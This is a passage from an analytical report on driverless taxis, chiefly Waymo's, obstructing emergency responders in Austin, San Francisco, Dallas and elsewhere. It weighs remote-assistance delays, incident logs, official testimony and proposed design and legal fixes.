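A second blockage that night was probably worse, though it has drawn less attention. Minutes after the first, the fire department had set up an ambulance corridor between Sixth and Seventh streets. Firefighters then reported four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told the council members that fire and police crews tried for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, to wave the cars southbound. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

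*Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, places the firefighters' reports between 2:10 and 2:30 am. The Austin officials' account is consistent with those times but doesn't confirm them.

Most of the known delay came before anyone contacted the company. Once responders did, the remote method worked, although Holmes did not say how long it took. An earlier call would probably have freed the corridor sooner, but making it would have taken someone away from a mass shooting. Paige Ellis, who chairs the council's mobility committee, called this a poor use of police and ambulance crews' time.

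Police Lieutenant William White said his department had noticed since July 2023 that driverless cars struggled with officers directing traffic and complied more with the signals. That doesn't fully explain why the cars didn't move on Guadalupe. If the light went through several cycles, they presumably had several greens. They may have been yielding to the ambulances behind them or to the people standing in the road. In either case, a rule that works in ordinary traffic would have kept them in the way, as apparently happened on Nueces Street.

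This evidence is weaker than the Nueces video and comes from testimony given on 29 April, about eight weeks later. The agenda in City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026) lists Patterson, Holmes and White as the officials briefing members on responders' encounters with driverless vehicles. They spoke for their departments, and Holmes appears to have relayed what crews told him. Waymo declined to attend, so nobody could give the company's version.

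### Whether the delay affected patients

Robert Luckritz, who heads the ambulance service, told reporters the day after the shooting that crews were on the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the blockage had "any impact on patient outcomes". Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reports that officials said again at the April meeting that the incident did not significantly hinder the response.

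The officials are in the best position to judge, and they had little reason to protect Waymo, which they were criticising at the same meeting. But the 57 seconds applies to the first crews, who arrived several minutes before the car blocked Nueces Street. The victims therefore already had help, but the figure doesn't show when the diverted ambulance arrived or whom it was meant to carry. The Austin Chronicle reports the officials' assurance only for the first blockage, on Nueces, and not for the ambulances queuing at Guadalupe. No published source contradicts Luckritz, but none gives a timeline of when patients received care.

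### The half hour before the area closed to the fleet

Neither blockage would have happened if Waymo had kept its cars out of the area. Austin expects operators to draw a geofence with a radius of roughly 1,000 feet (300 metres) around a major emergency scene. In March, Ellis said the city had learned that the closure took effect "about a half hour" after dispatchers told operators to stay clear, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*.

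Waymo told the station that it placed its first avoidance zones as soon as the city reported an incident, and enlarged them as the city clarified the scale. Patterson said the zone was "significantly smaller" than the city expected. The three statements are compatible if Waymo quickly drew a small zone and took half an hour to draw a large one. The size matters because a circle with half the radius covers only a quarter of the area.

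If dispatchers sent their message within a few minutes of the first call, a half-hour delay would have lasted until about 2:30 am. It would have been by far the longest delay of the night, covering the whole period when the cars were reportedly stacked at Guadalupe. But the half-hour figure is second-hand, because Ellis was repeating what the city had been able to find out. Neither the city's message nor Waymo's record of its zones is public.

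This delay depends on how quickly the city's message reaches someone at the company authorized to close streets to the fleet, and on how large an area that person closes. A remote operator's screen does not affect it. Waymo told the city that it planned to improve its emergency procedures.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

Seven weeks before the shooting, another Waymo in Austin did receive an answer to its query about a school bus's signals, but the answer, "No," was wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account also describes the traffic around the Waymo and the bus.

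At about 7:55 am on 12 January, in clear daylight, the bus stopped in the right westbound lane of a road with two lanes each way and a turning lane between them. The empty Waymo was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then used the next lane to overtake the bus. The Waymo's software sent its question, and a fourth car passed before the agent replied "No". The Waymo moved off, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

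The bus had exterior cameras, including some meant to catch drivers who ignore its stop arms, so the investigators did not need to rely on Waymo to know how traffic moved. The wording of the prompt and the reply presumably came from Waymo, which is a party to the investigation.

The preliminary account gives no times for the question or the answer. The exchange took place while one bus was picking up children, so it was probably short, and no stage was obviously slow. The agent erred either in taking in the scene or in deciding on an answer. The NTSB hasn't explained the mistake. Four cars driving past may have made it look as if the bus was not loading, but that is a guess.

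A quick reply had almost no value here, because the car had already done the right thing and had to wait until the bus left, whatever the agent said. But on Nueces Street, every second without a usable instruction added to the delay. If a centre pushes its agents to answer every request quickly, it gains little in cases like the one with the bus and raises the risk of a wrong answer.

The Texas Tribune reported that the car passed the bus because an agent incorrectly told it that it could. The NTSB has described the order of events but has not determined the probable cause. The software's role also needs explaining, since it could not determine on its own whether the bus's signals were active, even though the red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended. In December 2025, Waymo had told federal regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after earlier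 cases of this kind.

The problem continued after the update. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported that investigators had added a 25 March incident, in which a car passed a school bus, to the same inquiry. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began examining whether the recall had worked on 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes the defect as cars passing a bus "after initially slowing or stopping". That matches what happened on East Oltorf Street, but it does not show how many of the other cars had also received a wrong answer from an agent. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

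In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Engadget covered NHTSA's new inquiry in November 2026 in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The article mentioned the NTSB's investigation but no findings from it.

### A freeway fire near Redwood City

On 30 August 2025, a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280, south of San Francisco. The flames jumped the freeway, and the California Highway Patrol closed it in both directions. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that officers turned stranded southbound drivers round and escorted them the wrong way back to an exit. One of the vehicles was a Waymo carrying a passenger. It tried to continue south, then pulled onto the shoulder, where a driver filmed it reversing.

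Waymo's remote assistance team tried but could not get the car out, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. An employee then called 911 and asked officers to drive the car away and find transport for the passenger. A highway patrol officer called Waymo, which authorised him to drive the car, and he took it off the freeway to a car park. The highway patrol said the car was never in automated mode while travelling the wrong way.

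The company knew about the problem and had people working on it, so the trouble came at a later stage of the response than it did on Nueces Street. The way out was to drive the wrong way on a freeway, which an ADS that checks its operators' advice should normally reject. The police had made this temporarily safe, but the software may have been unable to verify that. A remote driver could perhaps have followed the other cars out, but Waymo does not allow remote driving.

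There is no published duration for any of the stages. Neither account describes the car delaying a fire engine, but it did take up an officer's time during a fire. TechCrunch identified at least six emergencies in which responders had to move Waymo cars out of traffic, even though the company has its own roadside staff.

### The Dallas explosion

A gas explosion destroyed much of an apartment complex in the Oak Cliff district of Dallas on 28 May 2026 and killed three people. Body-camera footage made public the following week shows a deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, dealing with an empty Waymo that sat sideways in a nearby street. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes most steps of the encounter.

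Banda first told the car several times to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel. He then pressed the button for rider support, and an assistant answered through the car's speakers. Banda explained that there was a fire round the corner and that the car had to move. The assistant replied, "One second". More than 30 seconds later, the car had not moved, and the assistant said the system seemed to be having a problem. Banda offered to drive the car himself, and the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. Waymo then unlocked the car, and Banda drove it out of the street. The whole interaction took about three and a half minutes.

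The 30-second wait after "One second" is the only part with a published length. The other three minutes or so covered Banda's attempts to command the car, the connection to the assistant, the identity check, the unlocking and the drive. The identity check is reasonable, because Waymo has to control who drives its cars, but the assistant raised it only after the remote attempt had failed. Asking for the badge number during the 30-second wait would have added no delay and might have saved some time at the end.

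Banda also started more slowly than the Austin officer, who scanned the QR code and was in the driver's seat about half a minute later. In March, Dallas officials had told The Texas Tribune that they were still working out how emergency crews should deal with driverless vehicles. Banda works for the county, not the city, so that may not explain the slow start, but a responder who knows the procedure can save more time than a faster operator could.

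It is less certain that the car delayed anyone. Waymo said the car was partway through a three-point turn and yielding to passing traffic when Banda approached, and that the street "remained clear" throughout. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* says the car was partially blocking the route that fire trucks needed. Both could be true, since a gap wide enough for cars may be too narrow for a fire engine. Banda recalled hearing sirens and said another engine was coming down the street with hoses as Waymo released the car to him. If he moved it just in time, the response took three and a half minutes but the clearance time was close to zero.

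According to Waymo, the cars in Dallas and on Nueces Street were both turning around in the road when they stopped to yield. This fault is narrower than a general inability to deal with emergencies and should be easier to fix. A car that is already sideways across the street needs to finish its turn or back out of the way before it yields.

### Other encounters with fire crews and police

Holmes told the Austin meeting about a Waymo that entered a fire scene in October 2025 and backed over a hose. The crew then filled the hose with pressurised water, which trapped the car. A remote operator's speed hardly matters by then, because the car may be unable to carry out any command. To prevent this, the operator would have had to stop the car before it backed over the hose.

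On 14 September 2026, an empty Waymo got in the way of an Austin fire engine that had its lights flashing and was trying to turn into a hotel driveway. A hotel guest, David Munoz, filmed it. The car news aggregator AutoSpies called it a "slow-motion standoff" but didn't say how long it lasted or include comment from the fire department or Waymo. The case shows that driverless cars were still obstructing Austin's fire crews six months after the shooting, but not which stage was slow or whether Waymo's changes since March had made any difference.

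Remote assistance has also moved cars at emergency scenes without anyone getting in. On 20 November 2026, a Waymo drove through police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix and stopped in the junction, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*. Waymo says the tape had come loose and fallen in front of the car, which inched forward until an officer signalled it to stop. In both accounts, the officer contacted Waymo, and the car then backed up and left by another street. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car from the traffic lane to the kerb.

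Neither account gives how long the car took to move. In Phoenix, as in Austin and Dallas, a police officer had to start the conversation. The Phoenix car had obeyed the officer's signal to stop, which suggests that hand signals sometimes work, but telling a car to stop is easier than waving it through a red light or round a fire engine.

### Crashes while a remote operator was in control

Remote driving might avoid some of these delays. Tesla, which permits it, has reported to NHTSA three crashes while a remote operator was moving the car. None took place at an emergency scene.

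- In Austin in July 2025, the ADS would not go forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for support. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In Austin in January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over while the car was stationary, drove straight on and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In Houston in May 2026, a car needed help to leave a dead-end street. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator tried to recover it.

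Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers all three crashes that happened under remote control. The damage was slight, though the monitor in the first crash suffered minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. All three cars were moving below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, so the limit reduced the harm but didn't prevent the crashes. The obstacles were all stationary, so an operator hurrying a car past hoses and firefighters would have a harder job.

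A search of the federal records for such crashes could easily miss two of them. The Houston report was the first in which Tesla listed the driver as remote. For the January crash, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) shows "None" in the "driver / operator type" field and the ADS as engaged, although a teleoperator had taken over, according to the written narrative. Tesla kept these narratives confidential until May 2026. Even the Houston case is not entirely clear, because Tesla's narrative describes a "remote assistance operator" supporting the ADS. The companies themselves submit the reports, which do not establish fault.

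Companies file these crash reports only after a crash, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek observes. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so its three crashes could have come from fifty sessions or fifty thousand. Waymo says its staff do not drive cars remotely, so it has no comparable crashes, and its record can't show whether remote driving is more dangerous than remote advice. Comparing Tesla's three crashes with Waymo's blocked streets would also be unfair without knowing how many stuck cars Tesla's operators moved safely and how quickly.

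### What a count of incidents leaves out

The Waymo cases have the same weakness. Bystanders are likely to film a driverless taxi blocking an ambulance and have no reason to film one that pulls over. The NTSB's account shows that a wrong answer can restart a car that had stopped correctly. Determining whether wrong answers are more common than late ones would require many more cases, collected regardless of outcome.

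Austin's public dashboard had 230 reported problems with driverless cars when The Texas Tribune checked it in March 2026, and 248 when The Austin Chronicle covered the April meeting. The reports date back to 2023 and include collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police. They are submitted voluntarily, and the city has not independently verified them. The 18 added between the two counts could reflect more failures, more cars on the road or more people reporting problems after a widely shared video.

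Waymo told the council members that its cars handled encounters with emergency vehicles smoothly at all hours, and that over six million miles in Austin they had been in 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than other drivers. The crash figure doesn't measure obstruction. The first claim could be true of nearly every encounter even with what happened on the night of 1 March. Testing it would require the number of times a Waymo met an emergency vehicle on a call, and how long the emergency vehicle waited each time.

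## The San Francisco blackout and responders' testimony

Each of those emergencies involved one car or a handful. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the power company PG&E cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped throughout the affected area. The California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that issue permits for driverless taxis, asked how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo (2026) answered in a public filing on 30 January, with a count from its own logs. Two weeks later, the city's transport agency filed evidence on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

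### Why dark signals produced a backlog

Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the ADS also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it may go, presumably in case the light is working and the car has failed to see it. The car waits at the junction until an agent replies. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the outage, that it had introduced these checks early in its deployment out of caution and that they had worked in smaller outages.

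Traffic signals began failing at noon during the San Francisco blackout, but according to Waymo, its cars had no notable trouble with them until about 5 pm. The cars' requests for confirmation from remote agents then rose far above their usual volume, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited.

Robotaxis blocking one another may also have added to the backlog. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed some doing so in that day's pictures. Even if an agent answers the car at the back of such a line, it can't move until the one in front has moved. Agents who treat each car as a separate case may not realise which to free first.

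It still isn't clear why the agents fell so far behind. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a confirmation, and all of them had come between 5 and 8 pm, cars in San Francisco would have sent about 39 requests a minute. The 70 agents in the earlier queue example could answer 140 a minute, though requests from other cities would have used some of that capacity. Probably the confirmations took longer than the 30 seconds assumed in that example, far fewer than 70 agents were available for them, or the requests came in a much sharper burst. Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how many agents were on duty that evening.

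### What Waymo counted

Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Several accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reported these as more than 1,500 stalled cars. But only 829 Waymos drove in the area during those hours, an average of nearly two stops per car.

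The Commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help, such as advice from an agent. Waymo argued in a footnote that unless an expert reviews each stop, nobody can be certain the agent's help was needed to get the car moving. It also said that the total may include cars held up by congestion, other people's erratic driving or a stationary vehicle in front.

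The log probably includes many long stops in which the car would have moved off with the traffic and so doesn't meet the definition of stuck. The total therefore overstates how often the system failed. It also omits shorter stops, even though holding up a fire engine for 110 seconds does real harm. Stops of two minutes and forty minutes count equally.

More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. For the rest, someone had to collect the car. Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved a car twice. Some of the retrieved cars were already parked out of the way of traffic.

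The city's figure for cars moved by responders is higher. Its records contain at least four incidents in which responders reported moving a stuck car, and the city thinks many more went unrecorded. The figures may differ partly because of what counts as moving a car. In Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, describes four junctions where police helped move cars, sometimes by calling the company or a tow truck.

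The figure of 7,000 dark signals comes from the blog post, not the filing. Waymo calls those crossings successful but doesn't say how many followed a long wait. A car that waited ten minutes and then crossed could be counted in both totals, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a failure rate.

The Commission also asked how long cars stood before anyone took corrective action, but Waymo didn't answer. The only long delays on record are those the city reported. It said stuck Waymos held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and a public transport vehicle for 41. City staff had reason to record the worst cases, so most of the stops were probably much shorter.

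### The same afternoon from both sides

| Time | Waymo's filing | The city's filing |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Cars begin to meet dark signals | |
| 2:20 pm | | Fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 pm | Cars start returning to depots because Waymo's own facilities have lost power | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation surge | |
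| 5:28 pm | | Staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | | Dispatchers call about a car blocking Grant Avenue near a fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6–8 pm | | Reports of stuck cars reach their peak |

The fire crew at the substation was blocked more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, when by Waymo's account agents were keeping up, so the surge doesn't explain it. The incident looks more like the Texas cases, in which a single car failed to get out of the responders' way.

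The ambulance had set out at 5:14 pm for an address near Natoma and 7th streets. At 5:55, staff called Waymo again to ask when its roadside team would arrive. By then the fix depended on someone crossing a gridlocked city, and a faster answer from a remote agent may no longer have helped. The 40-minute delay was far longer than the minute or two on Nueces Street in Austin. The city didn't report whether another crew had reached the patient in the meantime.

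On Grant Avenue, the first fire crew arrived within four minutes of dispatch, and the Waymo blocked a unit that came later. The city had already sent driverless car companies two messages telling them to avoid the area. At 5:46 pm, while a dispatcher was on hold, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire truck. She answered his early reports with a thumbs-up emoji, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a *San Francisco Chronicle* story. At 8:24 pm she wrote that all the locations had been clear since before 7. If that includes Grant Avenue, the car could have stood there for up to an hour and a quarter after the dispatchers' call.

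Suspending the ride service stopped new trips but left the cars on the street. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, later said that the company's protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, so it didn't cancel trips already under way. Empty cars also had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot, often through the same dark junctions. This probably helps explain why most reports of stuck cars came after the suspension. Suspending service earlier would have had more effect, and Waymo had known since about 3 pm that the outage was serious enough to affect its own buildings.

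### The telephone line

Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's dedicated hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls. The longest lasted 53 minutes. According to the city's written evidence, most of that call was spent on hold, though many accounts describe all 53 minutes as hold time. The other 30 calls averaged about three and a half minutes. These call times don't show how soon any car moved afterwards.

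The dispatchers had little time to spare, because they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day. The large majority of the calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, but a dispatcher on hold with Waymo cannot answer them.

A car's request for help and a dispatcher's call reach Waymo by different routes, so a delay in one need not affect the other. On 20 December both were slow, and SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the surge in requests from cars for the hotline delays too. If the same people or systems serve both, responders lose their backup when the cars are most likely to need it. Giving the hotline its own staff would protect against that fairly inexpensively. The published accounts of the hearing don't make clear how Waymo divides the work.

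The hotline had also failed before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes over an afternoon without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, this was the first time it took a text from the mayor to get Waymo to deal with the problem.

### What Waymo told the supervisors

On 2 March 2026, the day after the Austin shooting, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo about the blackout. Cooper said the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". He called its delay in establishing clear communication with the city unacceptable, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

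Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, replied that the operators' location "had no implications" for what happened. He is probably right about latency, but the number of operators is a more relevant question. Jain said that Waymo analyses demand in detail and can add agents to match it. On 20 December it evidently didn't add enough, or didn't add them in time.

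Cooper said the company had since improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the committee how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Supervisor Myrna Melgar concluded that the company's support was adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The published figures are consistent with her conclusion, because an average reply time of a few seconds across all of Waymo's requests does not rule out an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

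Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, said that firefighters can't always reach Waymo by telephone, and that when they do, the remote operator sometimes can't move the car. Firefighters then have to move it themselves. Carroll complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the company. Mahmood compared the dispatcher's long call with a state rule, due that July, that would give companies 30 seconds to answer.

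### Complaints from 2023

San Francisco officials had brought similar complaints to the Commission in August 2023, when Cruise was still running driverless taxis in the city. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) reported almost 600 incidents since driverless operations began, and about 50 written fire department reports of interference that year. On a slide about Cruise, they wrote that incidents in city records lasted from "minutes to hours". They also showed Cruise's answer to a federal question about its response times, with the figures redacted.

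The slides listed the people whom one stuck car could involve, including 911 dispatchers, police, traffic officers, company customer service staff, a remote advisor and a field team. The officials argued that eye contact, simple gestures and talking in person were much faster. A traffic officer can't safely leave a junction to talk to a remote advisor about a single car. In a review of sample incidents, both Cruise and Waymo had attributed some of the trouble to errors by their remote advisors. The officials said a car should get out of a fire crew's way "immediately".

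They were arguing against letting the two companies expand freely, and they gave a range of durations without showing how the incidents were distributed within it. Waymo's software has also changed a great deal since then. The slides are therefore weak evidence about response times today, but they show that the city was already asking for this information more than two years before the blackout.

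### The private meeting with federal regulators

In March 2026, emergency officials from San Francisco and Austin met privately with NHTSA. WIRED obtained a recording and published the details on 29 April in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Carroll told the regulators that some things that had improved were now "backsliding" and that the cars were committing more traffic violations. Rabbitt said that the cars' "default is to freeze" and that they were frequently blocking access to fire stations, which his department hadn't seen for a few years.

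Lieutenant William White of the Austin police raised the trouble with officers' hand signals that he would later describe to the city council in April, and said it contradicted what Waymo had told first responders. Nicole Jones, an assistant chief of the San Francisco police, said her officers had to put their heads inside the cars to speak to remote operators, and that the department wanted microphones on the outside. San Francisco's own filing from the month before mentions an exterior speaker or microphone system, so some cars may already have one, or officers may not know about it. Either way, working out how to talk to the operator delays officers in explaining where the car should go.

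The officials didn't know that the public would hear them, and WIRED found them blunter than officials usually are in public, which makes their frustration more believable. But they were still trying to influence a regulator, and they didn't give the rate at which cars got stuck. Waymo's paid rides had grown about tenfold in a year, to 500,000 a week across its cities, so responders could meet many more stuck cars even if each car had become less likely to get stuck. The total number of stuck cars matters most to a fire station, but only a rate would show whether the software had got worse.

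Austin officers said at a public council meeting on the day WIRED's story appeared that they had got through to Waymo quickly on the night of the shooting, but that on earlier occasions it had taken up to three minutes to reach a remote agent. That figure is a recollection of the worst cases, not an average. It also excludes the time an agent needs to understand the scene and move the car, so an ambulance crew could easily wait four minutes on a night without a blackout.

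NHTSA later backed the general complaint in a July 2026 letter to developers, citing "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to respond to them a "functional insufficiency", according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

### Waymo's reply and its training

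Waymo told WIRED that responders' feedback had improved its service and that it had trained more than 35,000 responders in person across the country, compared with the 2,500 it reported in August 2023. Shortly before the blackout, it also introduced an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA, 2025). Relations also seem to have improved somewhat. A spokesperson for Carroll's department told WIRED that talks with Waymo since the outage had been productive and had established clearer ways to escalate a problem.

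Training probably saves time when a single car is stuck, as the contrast between the officers in Austin and Dallas suggests. But it would not have shortened the 53-minute call, because the dispatcher already knew whom to phone. According to the 2023 slides, the companies' courses didn't address the problems responders were having, and separate training for each company was a burden.

At the San Francisco hearing, Cooper said that 1,000 of the city's responders had taken the online course. Mahmood replied that Waymo still seemed to expect responders to do its roadside work and was only offering to train them to do it better. However, Waymo has little choice but to train them as long as its own staff sometimes can't reach the scene first.

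### Putting the logs and the testimony together

Like the bystanders' videos, responders' testimony leaves out the encounters that went smoothly, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Waymo's log doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but it doesn't show which stops mattered. San Francisco found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. That is about one for every 38 stops in Waymo's log. As a count of the times a car was really in someone's way, the city's number is certainly too low, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports, and Waymo's is too high, because it includes stops in ordinary traffic.

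About a fifth of the 42 incidents mentioned emergency services, and fire department records show three in which Waymos hindered the department's crews. Those three are a small share of the 1,593 stops, but one of them involved the ambulance.

Matching the city's records with Waymo's would answer most of the open questions. For the car on Grant Avenue, the city has the times of its own warnings and calls. Waymo should have records of when the car stopped, whether and when it asked for help, when an agent answered and when the car moved. Together, these records would show the response time, the clearance time and which stage caused the delay. The city has asked for a joint review of this kind and says the results would help it design disaster exercises.

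The obstacle is confidentiality. Waymo at first refused to disclose even the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, and The Voice of San Francisco notes that a judge reprimanded the company for this. Waymo then released the total voluntarily but kept its trade secret claim over the stoppage data in its quarterly reports to the Commission. As of November 2026, according to the transport campaigner Hatlestad, the public versions of those reports still did not show how long stoppages last or where cars stop away from the kerb. A competitor might learn something about Waymo's business from the locations, but it is harder to see what it would learn from the durations.

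In the same filing, Waymo opposed a rule that would make companies report how long passengers wait to reach support staff. It called the rule premature and said there was no sign that customers had generally faced unreasonable waits.

### Later stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

San Francisco had another large stoppage after the blackout, on 4 July 2026, when driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes among the crowds leaving the fireworks. Some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks got caught in the same congestion, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Lurie then asked the state to make companies share live operating data with cities.

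Waymo paused its service on 18 November after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On 22 November, Lurie announced that the company had agreed to pause again the next day, before another storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing early costs the company fares, but it means the cars are already parked and don't need an agent.

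The closest foreign parallel is in Wuhan, China, where Baidu runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go. On the evening of 31 March 2026, its cars stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and sent officers out along with company staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

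One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road when his car stopped. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that customer service didn't answer and that he waited about half an hour before a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the onboard emergency call system responded. A journey of about 20 minutes took him nearly two hours. Chinese authorities later suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

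None of these accounts mentions a blocked ambulance, so the Wuhan case provides no evidence on clearance times at emergency scenes, but it does suggest another way a whole fleet can stop. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central systems rather than suffered a failure of their driving software. Baidu hadn't confirmed this when he spoke. In San Francisco the link held but the agents answered too slowly, so more agents would have helped. If Zhu is right, operators in Wuhan may have had no way to reach the cars, however many were on duty.

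Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that, after the blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that driverless fleets could cope with an earthquake, and Cummings called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations. A second operations centre would help if the first were overwhelmed or lost power, but if the mobile network went down, the cars would have to get out of the way without remote help. An earthquake could cause both problems at once.

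## Design changes and legal time limits

A car that can move out of the way by itself doesn't need an available operator or a working mobile network. Most of the changes that companies and lawmakers made in 2026 shorten only one stage of the response, such as the wait on the telephone, rather than giving cars this ability. Hardly any came with before-and-after measurements, so they have to be judged by which stage they affect and how long that stage took in real emergencies.

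### Fewer requests for help

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars asked remote agents to confirm that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic signals, and these requests lengthened the queue for help. The cars have since received an update to help them understand traffic signals in a power cut, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators. A car that recognises a power cut should need to ask less often, which also shortens the wait for other cars. In the illustrative burst of 1,600 requests, halving the number of requests nearly halved the last car's delay.

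The update creates a risk if it removes a useful check. A dark junction where drivers are taking turns can look much like one where an officer is holding traffic back, and a car that no longer sends a request to a remote operator may go at the wrong moment. The obvious way to measure the change is to compare how many requests the cars send per thousand dark signals before and after the update. Nobody outside Waymo can do this because the company hasn't published the number from the blackout.

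The recall of November 2026 deals with an earlier stage. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that it covers two faults, one in handling closed freeway lanes and the other at junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Waymo is fixing both with a software update, so the cars stay in service. Earlier that month, California regulators had banned the company from the state's freeways, citing closed lanes, construction zones and an incident in which a Waymo tried to drive past a patrol car running a rolling roadblock, weaving slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Two days before the recall, Waymo stopped using interstates nationwide.

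A car that tries to overtake a roadblock has not detected a problem, so it does not send a request. Only better recognition would have helped in that case, because more agents or a better screen make no difference until a request is sent. Better recognition is therefore the most valuable kind of change, if it works.

At hand-directed junctions, the recalled cars were failing to stay stopped, whereas the Austin crews complained that cars wouldn't go when waved on. An update that makes cars more likely to wait for an officer could leave the Austin problem unchanged or make it worse, so a fair test would count both kinds of error. The earlier school-bus recall is another reason for caution, because it apparently didn't end the problem.

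Better maps of temporary closures could also reduce requests. Tandon and colleagues point to the Work Zone Data Exchange, a US Department of Transportation project that publishes lane closures and detours in a form that cars can read. Its coverage is limited because local agencies have to take part. It suits planned roadworks much better than a street that a fire crew has just closed.

### Cars that take instructions at the scene

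*When Stopping Fails* mainly proposes that driverless cars should be able to interpret signals from people directing traffic. If a firefighter could wave a taxi to the kerb, the crew would not need to make a phone call, rely on a remote operator or use an override.

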